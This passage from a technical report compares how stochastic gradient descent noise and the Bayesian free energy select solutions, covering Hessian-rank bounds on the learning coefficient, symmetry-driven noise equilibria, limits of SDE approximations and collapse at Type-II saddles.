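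The post's values for λ are also twice as large as they should be. For a loss that behaves like w₁^(2k₁)w₂^(2k₂), the post takes λ to be the smaller of 1/k₁ and 1/k₂, but the volume law gives the smaller of 1/(2k₁) and 1/(2k₂). The error doesn't change which point is more degenerate, but it would double the λ log n term in the free energy.

### What the rank of the Hessian reveals about λ

The Hessian does carry some information about λ. Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, prove that at any local minimum of an analytic population loss,

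rank H ≤ 2λ.

They credit the idea to a sketch in an earlier paper. In the proof, they choose coordinates in which the loss, measured from its minimum, is ‖u‖² + R(v). The number of components in u is the rank of the Hessian, and R is a nonnegative remainder with no second-order terms. Adding R can only shrink the set of low-loss points, so λ is at least its value for ‖u‖² alone, which is half the rank.

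A low λ therefore requires a low rank, but a low rank doesn't guarantee a low λ. The same coordinates also give an upper limit. A nonnegative function with no second-order part can't have a cubic part either, because that would make it negative on one side. So R grows no faster than the fourth power of the distance, and each of its directions adds at most 1/4. For d parameters and rank M,

M/2 ≤ λ ≤ M/2 + (d − M)/4.

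With a million parameters and a Hessian rank of 10,000, λ can be anywhere between 5,000 and 252,500. It equals 5,000 exactly when the minima form a smooth surface and the loss has positive curvature in every direction perpendicular to it. Otherwise, λ also depends on higher-order terms of the loss, which can't be recovered from the Hessian's rank or trace.

Muta and Imaizumi also compared estimated values of λ with the Hessian eigenvalues of small networks at several parameter settings that all compute the zero function. For GELU networks, 2λ was roughly an upper bound on the number of large eigenvalues. For ReLU networks, whose loss is not analytic, the results didn't clearly support the inequality. Neither comparison is a precise test, because the eigenvalues fell off gradually and the number counted as large depends on the chosen cutoff.

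Their exact example, a linear network with 3 inputs, 2 hidden units and 10 outputs, is more informative. The network has to learn a rank-1 matrix, so one hidden unit is spare. They derive λ at three solutions. For uncorrelated inputs with unit variance, a short calculation gives the rank and trace.

| The spare unit's weights | Hessian rank | Hessian trace | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| only outgoing weights nonzero | 14 | 32 | 7 |
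| only incoming weights nonzero | 21 | 46 | 10.5 |
| all zero | 12 | 26 | 7 |

At the third solution, 2λ is 14 but the Hessian's rank is 12. The Hessian does not capture part of λ because the loss near the dead unit contains the squared product of the unit's incoming and outgoing weights, which is a fourth-order term.

Label noise of equal size on all ten outputs shrinks the spare unit's weights, whichever side they are on, because smaller weights lower the trace. The network's output is quadratic in these weights, so they decay exponentially, as θ does when k = 2. Starting from the second solution, λ falls from 10.5 towards 7. From the first, the trace and rank also fall, but λ stays at 7.

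## Where SGD noise and Bayesian free energy choose differently

In the linear network with a spare hidden unit, label noise never raised λ, so SGD and the free energy were at least compatible. The simplest case where they differ involves a symmetry, which can give a network a valley of solutions that compute the same function with the same loss and the same λ. The λ log n term is the same for all of these solutions, but the gradient noise still varies along the valley.

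### One valley, three kinds of noise

Consider a model with two weights, u and w, whose output is uwx and whose loss is (uwx − y)². Multiplying u by a positive number and dividing w by the same number leaves the loss on every example unchanged. Every ReLU neuron has this rescaling symmetry between its incoming and outgoing weights. Ziyin, Li and Ueda use the imbalance Q = u² − w² to study how far a training run drifts along the valley uw = c.

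Write g for the derivative of one example's loss with respect to the product uw, and ḡ for its average over examples. By the chain rule, the gradient on that example is wg for u and ug for w. Under gradient flow, then,

dQ/dt = −2u·wḡ + 2w·uḡ = 0,

so Q keeps its starting value forever.

Minibatch noise has the same form as the gradient. It moves (u, w) by a random multiple of (w, u), and to first order such a move doesn't change Q either. To second order it does, as label noise did in the earlier model with output uv. A step of size ε along (w, u) turns Q into

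(u + εw)² − (w + εu)² = (1 − ε²)Q,

which is closer to zero whether ε is positive or negative. Adding up these small losses in the SDE gives

dQ/dt = −T Var(g) Q.

The equation has no random term. As long as g differs between examples, Q decays to zero, and SGD ends where |u| = |w|. Ziyin, Li and Ueda call this the law of balance.

Isotropic noise perturbs u and w independently. The noise gives Q no average drift, but the variance of Q grows at rate 4s²(u² + w²), where s is the noise strength, so Q wanders without limit.

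In a simulation with x normal and y equal to x plus a normal error, Q stayed constant under noiseless gradient descent and fell to zero within 500 steps under SGD. With added Gaussian noise, the runs were still spreading along the valley after 500 steps. How fast Q falls under SGD depends strongly on the settings. If x and the error both have variance 1, Var(g) is 4 on the valley, and Q falls by a factor of e in B/(4η²) steps. At η = 0.01, that is 2,500 steps for single examples and 250,000 for batches of 100.

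A lower noise level slows the decay but doesn't change where it ends. Ziyin, Li and Ueda conclude that one can't treat SGD as gradient descent plus a small correction, because the two end at different places however small T is. The exception is a model that fits every example exactly, because minibatch noise is zero for such a model.

When u and w are vectors, SGD balances the noise instead of the norms. The law becomes

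d(‖u‖² − ‖w‖²)/dt = T(tr Σ_u − tr Σ_w),

where Σ_u and Σ_w are the parts of Σ that belong to u and w. In a two-layer ReLU network with 200 hidden neurons and noisy labels, the noise in the two layers became equal, while the norms became only roughly equal.

### What the posterior does along the valley

To see the Bayesian side, replace u and w by the product v = uw and the log-ratio θ = ½ log(u/w). For positive weights, u = √v e^θ and w = √v e^(−θ), and the area element is

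du dw = dv dθ.

The loss depends only on v, so without a prior the posterior is e^(−nL(v)) dv dθ, which is uniform in θ. Intervals of log(u/w) with equal length therefore have equal free energy for every n. The total weight is infinite because θ is unbounded, which is also why the dynamics under isotropic noise never reach a stationary distribution.

Ziyin, Li and Ueda describe this distribution as uniform in Q = u² − w². The change of variables gives a slightly different density, proportional to 1/√(Q² + 4v²) at fixed v, which falls off like 1/|Q| but still has an infinite integral. This correction does not affect the argument that SGD and the posterior differ.

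The posterior gives exactly equal weight to equal intervals of log(u/w), but not to patches of equal size in the (u, w) plane. The curvature across the valley is proportional to u² + w², which is smallest at the balanced point, so a small disc there holds more posterior weight than an equal disc elsewhere on the valley. It holds about 1.5 times as much as a disc at the point where u is four times w. Away from the balanced point, an interval of log(u/w) covers a longer stretch of the valley, which exactly offsets the lower weight per unit length.

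A Gaussian prior makes the posterior proper and centres it on the point SGD finds. If the prior variance is 1 and uw = 1, the density in θ is proportional to exp(−cosh 2θ), and log(u/w) has a standard deviation of about 0.85, so one weight is often twice the other. SGD has no spread in this direction, but the posterior keeps its spread however much data there is, because the likelihood does not depend on θ.

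SGD's stationary distribution lies on a lower-dimensional set, which has zero posterior probability, so the KL divergence between the stationary distribution and the posterior is infinite in both directions. Ziyin, Li and Ueda therefore argue that SGD may be fundamentally unsuitable for approximating a posterior when the loss has symmetries, and that using it this way may require removing the symmetries first.

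This seems right for parameters, but it matters less for predictions, since every point on the valley computes the same function. An infinite KL divergence is also a fragile measure, because a trace of added isotropic noise would make it finite while changing little else.

### Noise equilibria

Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extend the law to any symmetry of the form w → e^(ρA)w, where w now stands for all the parameters, A is a symmetric matrix and ρ is any real number. Rescaling is the case where A has +1 for the weights that grow and −1 for those that shrink. If A is the identity, the symmetry is scale invariance, which normalization layers create. Gradient flow conserves C = wᵀAw, and under SGD

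dC/dt = T tr(ΣA).

Their main theorem shows that each such valley has exactly one resting point, which they call a noise equilibrium, unless the noise vanishes. The argument is short. Moving along the symmetry by ρ multiplies the gradient by e^(−ρA). If A has eigenvalues μᵢ, and σᵢ² is the noise along the matching eigenvectors at the starting point, then

tr(ΣA) = Σ μᵢ σᵢ² e^(−2ρμᵢ).

Every term falls or stays constant as ρ grows, whatever the sign of μᵢ, so the sum crosses zero at most once. C also increases with ρ, so the noise raises C when it is too low and lowers it when it is too high.

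The resting point can be infinitely far away. Under scale invariance every μᵢ is 1, so the sum never reaches zero and the norm of the weights grows as long as there is noise. In small normalized tanh networks, Ziyin and colleagues saw the norm rise steadily under SGD and stay constant under gradient descent. Weight decay with a penalty γ‖w‖² stops the growth where T tr Σ = 4γ‖w‖². Since Σ scales as 1/‖w‖², the final norm is proportional to (T/γ)^(1/4).

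The posterior has a rule of its own for C. With a Gaussian prior of variance s², integration by parts gives

E[wᵀAw] = s² tr A

for any dataset and any n. (This identity is a calculation made for this report, not a result from either paper.) The loss drops out because it does not change along the symmetry. So the prior alone fixes the average of C under the posterior, whereas SGD's value depends on the noise in the data.

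SGD noise, weight decay and the Bayesian posterior balance the weights differently in a two-layer linear network with 100 inputs and 10 outputs. If the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance and the label noise has equal variance on every output, SGD noise reaches equilibrium when each hidden neuron's incoming weights have 10 times the squared norm of its outgoing weights. Gradient descent with weight decay makes the two squared norms equal. Under the posterior, with a Gaussian prior of variance s² on each weight, the incoming squared norm is larger by 90s² on average. With as many outputs as inputs, all three give equal norms, though the posterior does so only on average.

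In their linear experiments, with 30 inputs, 30 outputs and 40 hidden neurons, SGD moved the two layers to the predicted equilibrium. Gradient descent from the same starting point ended more than an order of magnitude away from it. Nonlinear networks have no exact symmetry of this kind between whole layers, but tanh, ReLU and swish (a smooth activation) networks trained to reproduce 40 noisy inputs still came visibly close to the same condition.

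This balancing can stop at solutions that fit all the data. Ziyin and colleagues regard such solutions as irrelevant to large language models, whose training text far exceeds their size. But in a small image classifier that reaches zero training loss, balancing has to happen before that point or rely on label noise.

### Lower noise or lower curvature

*Shape Matters* separates two biases that noise can introduce. Any noise can move a run out of a sharp minimum. Noise whose strength depends on the parameters also moves the run toward parameters where the noise is weaker, which Gaussian noise of constant strength does not do.

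HaoChen and colleagues tested the distinction on a VGG19 image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, where large batches had reduced accuracy. Adding Gaussian noise at its best-tuned strength recovered about 2 percentage points, while label noise recovered about 15 and matched small-batch training.

In their squared-parameter regression, the weight on feature j is vⱼ². When the true weights are zero and there are at most a third as many examples as features, then with probability at least 0.9 over the data, the integral of e^(−βL) is infinite at every inverse temperature β. The Bayesian posterior therefore cannot be normalized, and Langevin dynamics has no stationary distribution, whereas SGD with label noise recovers the sparse true weights in the same model.

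The comparison is a little unfair to Bayesian learning because it omits the usual prior. A Gaussian prior on vⱼ contributes a factor exp(−vⱼ²/2s²) to the posterior. Each weight is vⱼ², so the negative log of this factor is an ℓ1 penalty on the weights. The penalty favours sparse solutions, as label noise does. The posterior in this model can therefore share SGD's preference, but because of the prior rather than the noise.

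Lower noise need not mean lower curvature. In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, Xu and colleagues replace SGD by the objective it approximately minimizes at small learning rates,

L + (η/4) E‖∇L_batch‖²,

where the average runs over minibatches. Among the global minima, the second term selects the ones with the smallest gradient noise. In the earlier example with two outputs, these were sharper than necessary because only one label was noisy. Xu and colleagues found that unbalanced label noise also leads to sharper solutions in ReLU networks, recurrent networks and transformers. Switching from SGD to full-batch gradient descent during training stopped the sharpening, which is good evidence that the minibatch noise caused it.

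Changing which outputs are noisy affects SGD but not a posterior built from the same squared loss. If the labels are Vx plus errors with covariance Σ_ε, the expected loss is that of the clean labels plus ½ tr Σ_ε, which doesn't depend on the model's parameters.

An older construction does not show the same thing, though it appears to. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* uses a loss with two parameters and four minima. Two lie on the w₁-axis with Hessian trace 8 − 2a, and two on the w₂-axis with trace 8 + 10a, for some a > 0. The gradient noise acts only along w₁, and its strength is proportional to w₁. If the noise is strong enough and SGD converges at all, it converges to the sharper pair, because those are the only minima where the noise is zero.

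The sharper pair of minima is also deeper, with a loss of −(1 + a)²/4 compared with −1/4 at the flatter pair. At a = 0.1 the difference is about 0.05, and with 1,000 examples the posterior prefers the sharper pair by a factor of about e^52. The example shows that SGD can prefer sharp minima, but the posterior prefers them here too. If the noise were on w₂ instead, SGD would, by the same reasoning, go to the flatter, shallower pair, while the posterior would still prefer the sharper one.

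### Stopping at a maximum

SGD noise and Bayesian free energy differ most in how they treat points that are not minima. The constructions in *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* show that the average loss can have little influence on where SGD converges.

Suppose each example has loss ½hw², with h = 1 for half the examples and h = −2 for the rest. The average loss is −w²/4, which has a maximum at zero. With batch size 1 and learning rate η = 1, each step either sets w to zero or triples it. After 20 steps, fewer than one run in a million still has a nonzero w. As with geometric Brownian motion, the average of w over all runs still grows, by a factor of about 3,300, so a proof that SGD escapes on average would not describe a typical run.

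The trap doesn't need such a special learning rate, since for these curvatures it holds for any η between 0.5 and about 1.28. In simulations, 2,000 runs at η = 0.8 concentrated at the maximum. Adding a w⁴/4 term to the loss creates two minima at w = ±0.71, but no run converged to them, even though many started nearby.

Below the threshold, SGD escapes, but it can take a very long time. With curvatures of 1 and −1.1, a typical run needs at least about 880 steps to grow by a factor of e at any learning rate η up to 1. Full-batch gradient descent needs about 20 at η = 1.

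A posterior instead concentrates near the minima. With the quartic term, the loss at the maximum is 1/16 higher than at the minima, so with 1,000 examples the posterior density at the maximum is e^(−62.5) times the density at the minima, a ratio too small for any difference in λ to offset.

The same happens in a network with one hidden neuron, a squaring activation, and a single input whose label is −1 or 2 with equal probability. The best achievable loss is 2.25, and a line of saddle points has loss 2.5. At a learning rate of η = 0.001, every run reached the best solutions. At η = 0.1, all 1,000 runs ended at the saddle where both weights are zero. Training diverges above about η = 0.108. Ziyin and his co-authors call these toy constructions far from practice, and it is still unknown whether large networks stop at saddle points for this reason.

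### Thresholds in η and in n

Where SGD and the posterior both drop weak signals, they set the cutoff by different rules. The comparison below is an unpublished heuristic calculation made for this report.

In the loss ¼(w² − s)², s is the strength of a signal in the data and w² is how much of it the model has learned. With label noise of size ζ and single-example batches, SGD drops the signal when s is below ½ηζ², the collapse threshold from the linear student.

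For the posterior, compare two regions. Near w = ±√s the loss is zero and the curvature is ordinary, so λ = 1/2 and the free energy is about ½ log n. Near w = 0 the loss is s²/4. If s is small the loss is nearly quartic there, so take λ = 1/4, which gives ns²/4 + ¼ log n. The two are equal at

s = √(log n / n),

and below this strength the posterior drops the signal.

| n | Posterior threshold | SGD threshold (η = 0.1, ζ = 1) |
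|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.030 | 0.05 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0037 | 0.05 |

Suppose s = 0.1, n = 10,000, η = 0.1 and ζ = 2. The SGD threshold is 0.2, so SGD drops the signal. But the posterior favours keeping it by odds of several billion to one, because dropping it worsens the fit term by 25 and lowers the complexity term by only 2.3.

Now suppose s = 0.005, with η = 0.01, ζ = 0.1 and the same n. The SGD threshold is 0.00005, so SGD keeps the signal and holds w² at about 0.005 ± 0.0007. The posterior drops the signal, because doing so raises the fit term of the free energy by only 0.06 and lowers the complexity term by 2.3. Dropping it seems the better choice, since a correlation estimated from 10,000 examples with unit noise has a sampling error of about 0.01, twice the size of this signal. SGD would also need a long run to learn the signal, because near zero w takes 20,000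 steps to grow by a factor of e. A shorter run would miss it regardless of gradient noise.

In the posterior, the signal fades gradually as s falls from roughly 0.03 to 0.01, rather than vanishing at the single threshold the formula gives. At s = 0.03 and n = 10,000, integrating the exact density shows that only about 12% of the weight lies within half the distance from zero to either peak. At s = 0.01 the two peaks have nearly merged, and the density at zero is 78% of its maximum. Neither worked case falls in this range.

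The scaling is more reliable than the constants, and it is another argument against a single conversion from learning rate to sample size. Under isotropic noise, the effective number of examples n* is proportional to 1/η, so a tempered posterior's threshold would grow like √η, ignoring the logarithm, while SGD's grows like η. One could tune η to match the posterior at one dataset size, but the match would fail at another setting. Counting the signals that survive at several learning rates, with the label noise fixed, would be an easy way to tell the two rules apart.

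SGD and the posterior treat most signals the same way. At the settings in the table with n = 10,000, they differ only for strengths between about 0.03 and 0.05. Both keep much stronger signals and drop much weaker ones. This agreement depends on label noise, because minibatch noise alone removes strong signals before weak ones, which the posterior never does.

At s = 0, SGD noise and Bayesian free energy agree for every η and n. Label noise of any size takes w to zero, and the posterior also concentrates there, with λ = 1/4. Singular learning theory is mostly about cases like this, where the truth lies exactly on the singularity. The two can disagree in other such cases, because SGD can stop partway along a degenerate line, as it did on (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁⁴.

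## When a stochastic differential equation stops describing SGD

Most of the stationary densities and collapse thresholds so far come from the SDE. The theorems that justify replacing SGD with the SDE cover shorter training runs than most of these results require, and they are hardest to apply near degenerate points.

### What the approximation theorem proves

Li, Tai and E (2018), in *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I*, proved the standard result, which they had stated informally in *Stochastic modified equations and adaptive stochastic gradient algorithms* (2015). Minibatches drive SGD and Brownian motion drives the SDE, so comparing one run of each makes no sense. Li, Tai and E compare distributions instead. Fix a length of time t₁, which takes SGD t₁/η steps. The SDE is a weak approximation of order α if, for every smooth test function g that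 grows no faster than a polynomial,

|E g(SGD after k steps) − E g(SDE at time kη)| ≤ K η^α for all k ≤ t₁/η,

where K does not depend on η. The test functions include all polynomials, so the bound covers the mean, the variance and every higher moment.

Li, Tai and E prove that the SDE dw = −∇L dt + √(TΣ) dW approximates SGD to order 1. Replacing L by L + (η/4)‖∇L‖² in the first term raises the order to 2. For an approximation of order α, they show that the mean and covariance of one SGD step match those of the SDE over one interval up to an error of order η^(α+1). Adding these errors over t₁/η steps gives a total error of order η^α. The proof does not require the minibatch noise to be Gaussian.

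The main condition for approximating SGD with a stochastic differential equation is that each example's gradient changes at a bounded rate with the parameters. The loss w⁴ violates this far from zero, because the rate of change of its gradient, 4w³, grows without bound. Li, Tai and E suggest changing the loss at large parameter values that runs never reach, so the condition does not rule out degenerate minima.

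Order 1 is a weak guarantee, though. *Error analysis for stochastic gradient optimization schemes using modified equations* (2024) points out that gradient flow, which has no noise, is also an order-1 approximation of SGD. Over a fixed time and at a fixed batch size, the noise changes averages by an amount proportional to η, which is the error that order 1 allows. By the same reasoning, an SDE with isotropic noise of similar strength would also qualify. The order-1 theorem therefore cannot support any claim that depends on the shape of Σ. *Stochastic Differential Equations models for Least-Squares Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) also requires the SDE's noise to have the same degenerate shape as SGD's, and finds this particularly important when SGD trains on a finite dataset.

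### Runs longer than the theorem covers

The theorem covers about 1/η steps. K depends on t₁, the number of parameters and the bounds on the gradients, and Li, Tai and E do not estimate how fast it grows. Drift along a valley of minima takes about 1/η² steps. Even if errors grew only in proportion to time, the order-1 bound would by then be as large as the drift, while the order-2 bound would still be of size η.

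The SDE's stationary distribution is even harder to justify as a description of SGD, because it concerns infinite time at a fixed η. Bounds that hold for all time exist for strongly convex losses, but these losses curve upward in every direction everywhere, so they have no degenerate minima.

Ziyin, Li and Ueda point out that the order in which the long-time and small-noise limits are taken changes the result. In their model with output uwx, the imbalance u² − w² keeps its initial value if T goes to zero at a fixed time, but it vanishes for any positive T if time goes to infinity first. At T = 0.001, with the earlier decay rate of 4T, 96% of the imbalance remains at t = 10 and 2% at t = 1,000. The SDE describes this decay correctly, so the example isn't evidence against it.

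### Where Σ loses rank

The SDE contains the matrix square root of Σ, which may not be smooth where the noise vanishes in some direction. With one parameter and Σ = w², the root is |w|, which has a kink at zero. Li, Tai and E handle this by averaging the root over a small ball, proving the bound for the smoothed equation, and then shrinking the ball. The method works because the root still changes at a bounded rate if the per-example gradients do, so the kink does not invalidate the bound for the distribution of a single run.

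The usual SDE can fail when one compares two runs of SGD that use the same minibatches. Suppose the gradient on example i is hᵢw, and the runs start at w₀ and −w₀. Each step multiplies both parameters by the same factor 1 − ηh, where h is the minibatch average of hᵢ, so the runs remain mirror images. In the SDE, the noise term is a multiple of |w| dW, so a shared noise increment pushes both runs in the same direction, moving one away from zero and the other toward it. The SDE therefore gets the distribution of each run right but not their joint distribution. A standard test of stability for random dynamics is whether two runs with the same noise merge, and the usual SDE can give the wrong answer.

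Gess, Kassing and Konarovskyi (2023), in *Stochastic Modified Flows, Mean-Field Limits and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, avoid the square root by giving each training example its own Brownian motion Wᵢ. For a dataset of n examples and a batch size of 1, their equation is

dw = −∇(L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²) dt + √(η/n) × sum over i of (∇ℓᵢ − ∇L) dWᵢ.

The noise in the new equation still has covariance ηΣ, so a single run behaves as before. But the noise now changes sign with the gradients, so mirror-image runs stay mirror images. Gess and colleagues prove an error of order η² for any number of runs that share their minibatches, assuming only that the per-example losses are smooth enough. They also extend the equation to very wide networks with one hidden layer. Ramachandran and Sra also use per-example gradients to repair the invariant-set proof. The bound still applies to a fixed time, so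 the new equation does not extend the theory to longer runs.

### Where the Hessian loses rank

The theorems about slow drift along minima assume a Hessian of constant rank, so that jitter across the valley settles before the run moves along it. In the crossing valleys, suppose the output is uv, the target is 0, the label errors are ±δ, and the run is on the u-axis. The curvature across this axis is u², so the jitter in v settles in about 1/(ηu²) steps. The drift shrinks u by a factor of e in 2/(η²δ²) steps. The jitter therefore settles much faster than u drifts only while u² is much larger than ηδ²/2, which fails close to the singular point at u = 0.

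The jitter therefore settles first only if u² is much larger than ½ηδ², which is also the variance of the jitter. With η = 0.01 and δ = 0.5, the argument fails within about 0.035 of the crossing, where the run is as far from one axis as from the other and no longer follows either valley. This region shrinks as η decreases but always contains the crossing, the only point on these valleys with higher multiplicity.

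When the stochastic differential equation stops describing SGD, the exact rule for u² − v² from the earlier uv model still holds. Only the separation of fast jitter from slow drift breaks down.

### Saddles where the noise vanishes

Near some points it is easier to give up the SDE and analyze the steps directly. Ziyin and colleagues do this for what they call Type-II saddles. They use "saddle" for any critical point that is not a local minimum, including a local maximum. At a Type-I saddle the gradient noise persists, so it can push SGD away. At a Type-II saddle, the gradient on every example is zero in all directions where the average loss is flat or curves downward. In the simplest case it is zero in every direction. Close to such a point θ*, a step is

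θ ← θ − ηĤ(θ − θ*),

where Ĥ is the Hessian of the minibatch loss. The gradient and its noise both shrink in proportion to the distance.

Symmetries create many of these points. In a fully connected network whose activation is roughly linear near zero, the point where a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are all zero is a Type-II saddle for any data and any differentiable loss, unless it is a local minimum. Networks initialized with small weights therefore begin training near such a saddle. In a small ReLU network, training runs left a Type-I saddle immediately but a Type-II saddle only after a delay.

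If only one direction matters, Ĥ reduces to a random number h, and each step multiplies the distance from the saddle by |1 − ηh|. The logarithm of the distance is then a sum of independent terms. By the law of large numbers, it grows like t times the average term after t steps. SGD therefore converges to the saddle in probability if and only if

E log|1 − ηh| < 0.

This average is the Lyapunov exponent, the long-run growth rate of the log-distance. Weight decay of strength γ adds γ to every h. With more directions, the factors become matrices and the sign of the largest Lyapunov exponent decides the outcome. This exponent generally has no formula, but one can estimate it by simulation.

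For example, let h be 0.9 or −1.1 with equal probability. The average curvature is −0.1, so the point is a local maximum. Taking one step with each value of h multiplies the distance from the maximum by |(1 − 0.9η)(1 + 1.1η)| = |1 + 0.2η − 0.99η²|, which is below 1 when η is between 0.202 and 1.526. In the SDE, θ follows the geometric Brownian motion from the earlier collapse argument, with μ = 0.1 and ζ² = η, so the maximum is attractive whenever η exceeds 0.2.

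| η | Change in log-distance per step, SGD | Same, SDE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.0050 | +0.0050 |
| 0.5 | −0.080 | −0.075 |
| 1 | −0.78 | −0.40 |
| 1.5 | −0.04 | −0.98 |
| 1.6 | +0.10 | −1.12 |

The SDE sets no upper limit on the learning rate η at which the run is drawn to zero, because continuous motion cannot overshoot. At η = 1.6, an SGD step on an example with curvature −1.1 multiplies the distance from zero by 2.76, and a step on an example with curvature 0.9 overshoots zero and multiplies the distance by 0.44. Together, the two steps multiply the distance by 1.21, so the run moves away from zero.

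The order-2 SDE gives a slightly less accurate threshold than the order-1 SDE in this case. Its extra term changes the threshold to 2 × 0.1/E[h²], or 0.198, while the order-1 value is 0.2 and the exact value is 0.202. Ziyin and colleagues get the same formula by expanding the logarithm to second order in η.

The example also describes a neuron with one incoming weight w and one outgoing weight u. Near zero, its loss is a constant minus xy·uw. If xy is 1.1 or −0.9 with equal probability, the correct sign for uw is positive. The sum u + w has the curvatures above, while the difference u − w has the opposite curvatures and shrinks when η is below 1.32. Below 0.202, the neuron leaves zero with the correct sign. Between 0.202 and 1.32, both the sum and the difference shrink, and the neuron collapses to zero. Between 1.32 and 1.53, only the difference grows, so the neuron leaves zero with the wrong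 sign. Above 1.53, both grow. The SDE has only the first two regimes. In simulations with Gaussian data, Ziyin and colleagues found that the wrong-sign regime seemed to disappear as the dataset grew, while the small-η boundary of the collapse regime looked the same for every dataset.

### Averages miss the collapse

As in the earlier traps, the average over runs can grow while a typical run collapses. In the example, each step multiplies the mean of θ² by 1 + 0.2η + 1.01η², so the mean grows at every learning rate. Ziyin and colleagues prove that at any saddle of this kind, the average distance from the saddle does not converge to zero from almost any starting point.

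In one experiment, SGD trained a single swish neuron on 100 noisy data points. The loss had a sharp minimum that generalized well, a flatter one that generalized worse, and a Type-II saddle at zero. A theory based on the mean square distance implies that a run starting at the sharp minimum should jump to the flatter one as the learning rate rises. Instead, it jumped to the saddle, as did runs that started at the flatter minimum. At still higher learning rates, training diverged.

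The evidence from larger networks is less exact. Ziyin and colleagues trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 using SGD without momentum, replacing some labels with random ones at each step. Strong noise produced networks with sparse weights, and under strong noise test accuracy was best close to the boundary of the sparse regime. Because they ran SGD itself, the collapse cannot be an artefact of the SDE. But they did not measure h or a Lyapunov exponent in these networks, so the comparison with the theory is qualitative.

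### Refining the steps

One can test whether SGD behaves like its SDE by splitting each step into k steps of size η/k and multiplying the gradient noise by √k, which keeps the noise per unit of time the same. The procedure is ordinary SGD at k = 1 and approaches the SDE as k grows. If the result changes with k, the SDE is not a good description of SGD.

In the example with η = 1.6, the log-distance grows by 0.10 per original step. Halving the steps (k = 2) turns this escape into collapse, with the log-distance falling by 2.2 per original step. It falls by 1.6 with k = 4 and by 1.2 with k = 16, approaching the SDE's 1.12.

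In *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations*, Li, Malladi and Arora (2021) studied when an SDE stops describing SGD on neural networks. According to *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* (2025), they compared SGD directly with a fine discretization of the SDE to look for deviations at large η/B.

The SDE can also miss the effect of batch size, because it depends on η and B only through T = η/B. In the example with batches of 4, drawn with replacement, the maximum attracts SGD when η is between about 0.74 and 2.89, so T is between 0.18 and 0.72. With single examples, the range of T is 0.20 to 1.53. At T = 1, SGD therefore collapses to the maximum with single examples but moves away from it with batches of 4, although the SDE is identical.

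### What the SDE gets right

The SDE still describes collapse well at small learning rates. It keeps SGD's flat invariant sets, and in the example its collapse threshold is accurate to 1%. Chen and colleagues leave extending their theorems to discrete steps for future work. They simulated the double well and the single neuron with the SDE, not SGD, so the agreement with the predicted thresholds confirms the mathematics but doesn't test how well the SDE approximates SGD. Only their image classifier experiments used SGD itself.

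The SDE's threshold is accurate when η|h| is small for every example that matters. This holds if the average downward curvature is weak compared with the variation between examples. In the earlier example with curvatures 1 and −2, which average −0.5, the SDE gives a threshold of 0.44, while the exact threshold is 0.5.

Rare examples with extreme curvature cause larger errors. Suppose 999 examples in 1,000 have h = −0.1 and one has h = 30. The SDE uses the variance of h, which is 0.9 and comes almost entirely from the outlier, and predicts collapse for η above 0.15. In single-example SGD, the outlier contributes only log |1 − 30η| about once in 1,000 steps, which is too rare to offset the steady growth from the other examples. At η = 0.2, the log-distance grows by an average of 0.021 per step. SGD collapses only in a narrow range of η around 1/30, where a step on the outlier lands almost exactly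 on zero. Establishing collapse therefore requires knowing the distribution of h, not just its variance.

### Equations that keep the step size

Finite steps also matter in the steep directions. Networks trained with gradient descent typically reach the "edge of stability", where η times the largest Hessian eigenvalue is close to 2. Expansions that assume this product is small, including the order-2 SDE, are then not justified. For example, the jitter variance under label noise is ηδ²/(2 − ηh), which is ten times the SDE's value at ηh = 1.8. *A Hessian-Aware Stochastic Differential Equation for Modelling SGD* (2024) proposes including the Hessian in the SDE.

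Schmid and Murray (2026), in *Stochastic learning flow*, instead derive equations for the mean and covariance of the parameters directly from the discrete update. They expand the distribution after one step in powers of η, keep a second time derivative that the usual derivation drops, and assume that the distribution stays close to Gaussian. The mean then follows the gradient of

L + ½ tr(SH),

where S is the covariance of the parameters across runs. The second term pushes the mean away from sharp regions, more strongly when the runs are more spread out.

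Ignoring additive noise, SGD's variance in a direction with curvature h changes at a relative rate of −2E[h] + ηE[h²]. If h is the same for every minibatch, this rate is −h(2 − ηh), so the variance grows when h > 2/η. The SDE's rate lacks the term ηE[h]², so its variance shrinks for any positive constant h. Variation in h between minibatches lowers SGD's threshold on E[h]. At η = 0.1, the threshold is 20 without variation and 18 if h has a standard deviation of 6.

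Schmid and Murray compared these equations with many SGD runs. For a deep linear network with big steps and small batches, their predicted learning curves came much closer to the real ones than those of gradient flow did. On a nonlinear classifier of handwritten digits, the correction to the mean helped more as the batch noise increased, and the predicted covariance matched the measured one. The equations failed where the parameters' distribution was far from Gaussian.

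Collapse onto a Type-II saddle is such a case. In the example with h = 0.9 or −1.1, the variance grows at the rate 0.2 + 1.01η, which is positive at every learning rate, including those at which almost every run converges to the saddle. A theory of the mean and covariance can correct the SDE in steep directions, but describing collapse requires tracking the logarithm of the distance to the saddle, as the Lyapunov exponent does.

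## Learning coefficients measured at the end of training

The limits of the SDE matter less if one measures where SGD ends up. One can train the same network with different amounts of gradient noise, estimate the learning coefficient λ at the final parameters of each run, and check whether the noisier runs end at lower values. Lau and colleagues built an estimator for λ. Hennick and De Baerdemacker rely on it, as does *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*.

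### How the estimator works

Let w* be the trained parameters. Lau and colleagues define a probability density around them:

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL(w) − ½γ‖w − w*‖²).

The first term is the likelihood at inverse temperature β, which they set to 1/log n. The second is a pull of strength γ back toward w*, which keeps the sampler in one basin. SGLD then draws samples from this density. It starts at w*, and each step is

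w ← w + ½ν[−nβ∇L_batch(w) + γ(w* − w)] + √ν z,

where ν is the step size and z is fresh standard normal noise in every coordinate. The early steps (the burn-in) don't count. The estimate, written λ̂, is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss over the remaining steps − L(w*)).

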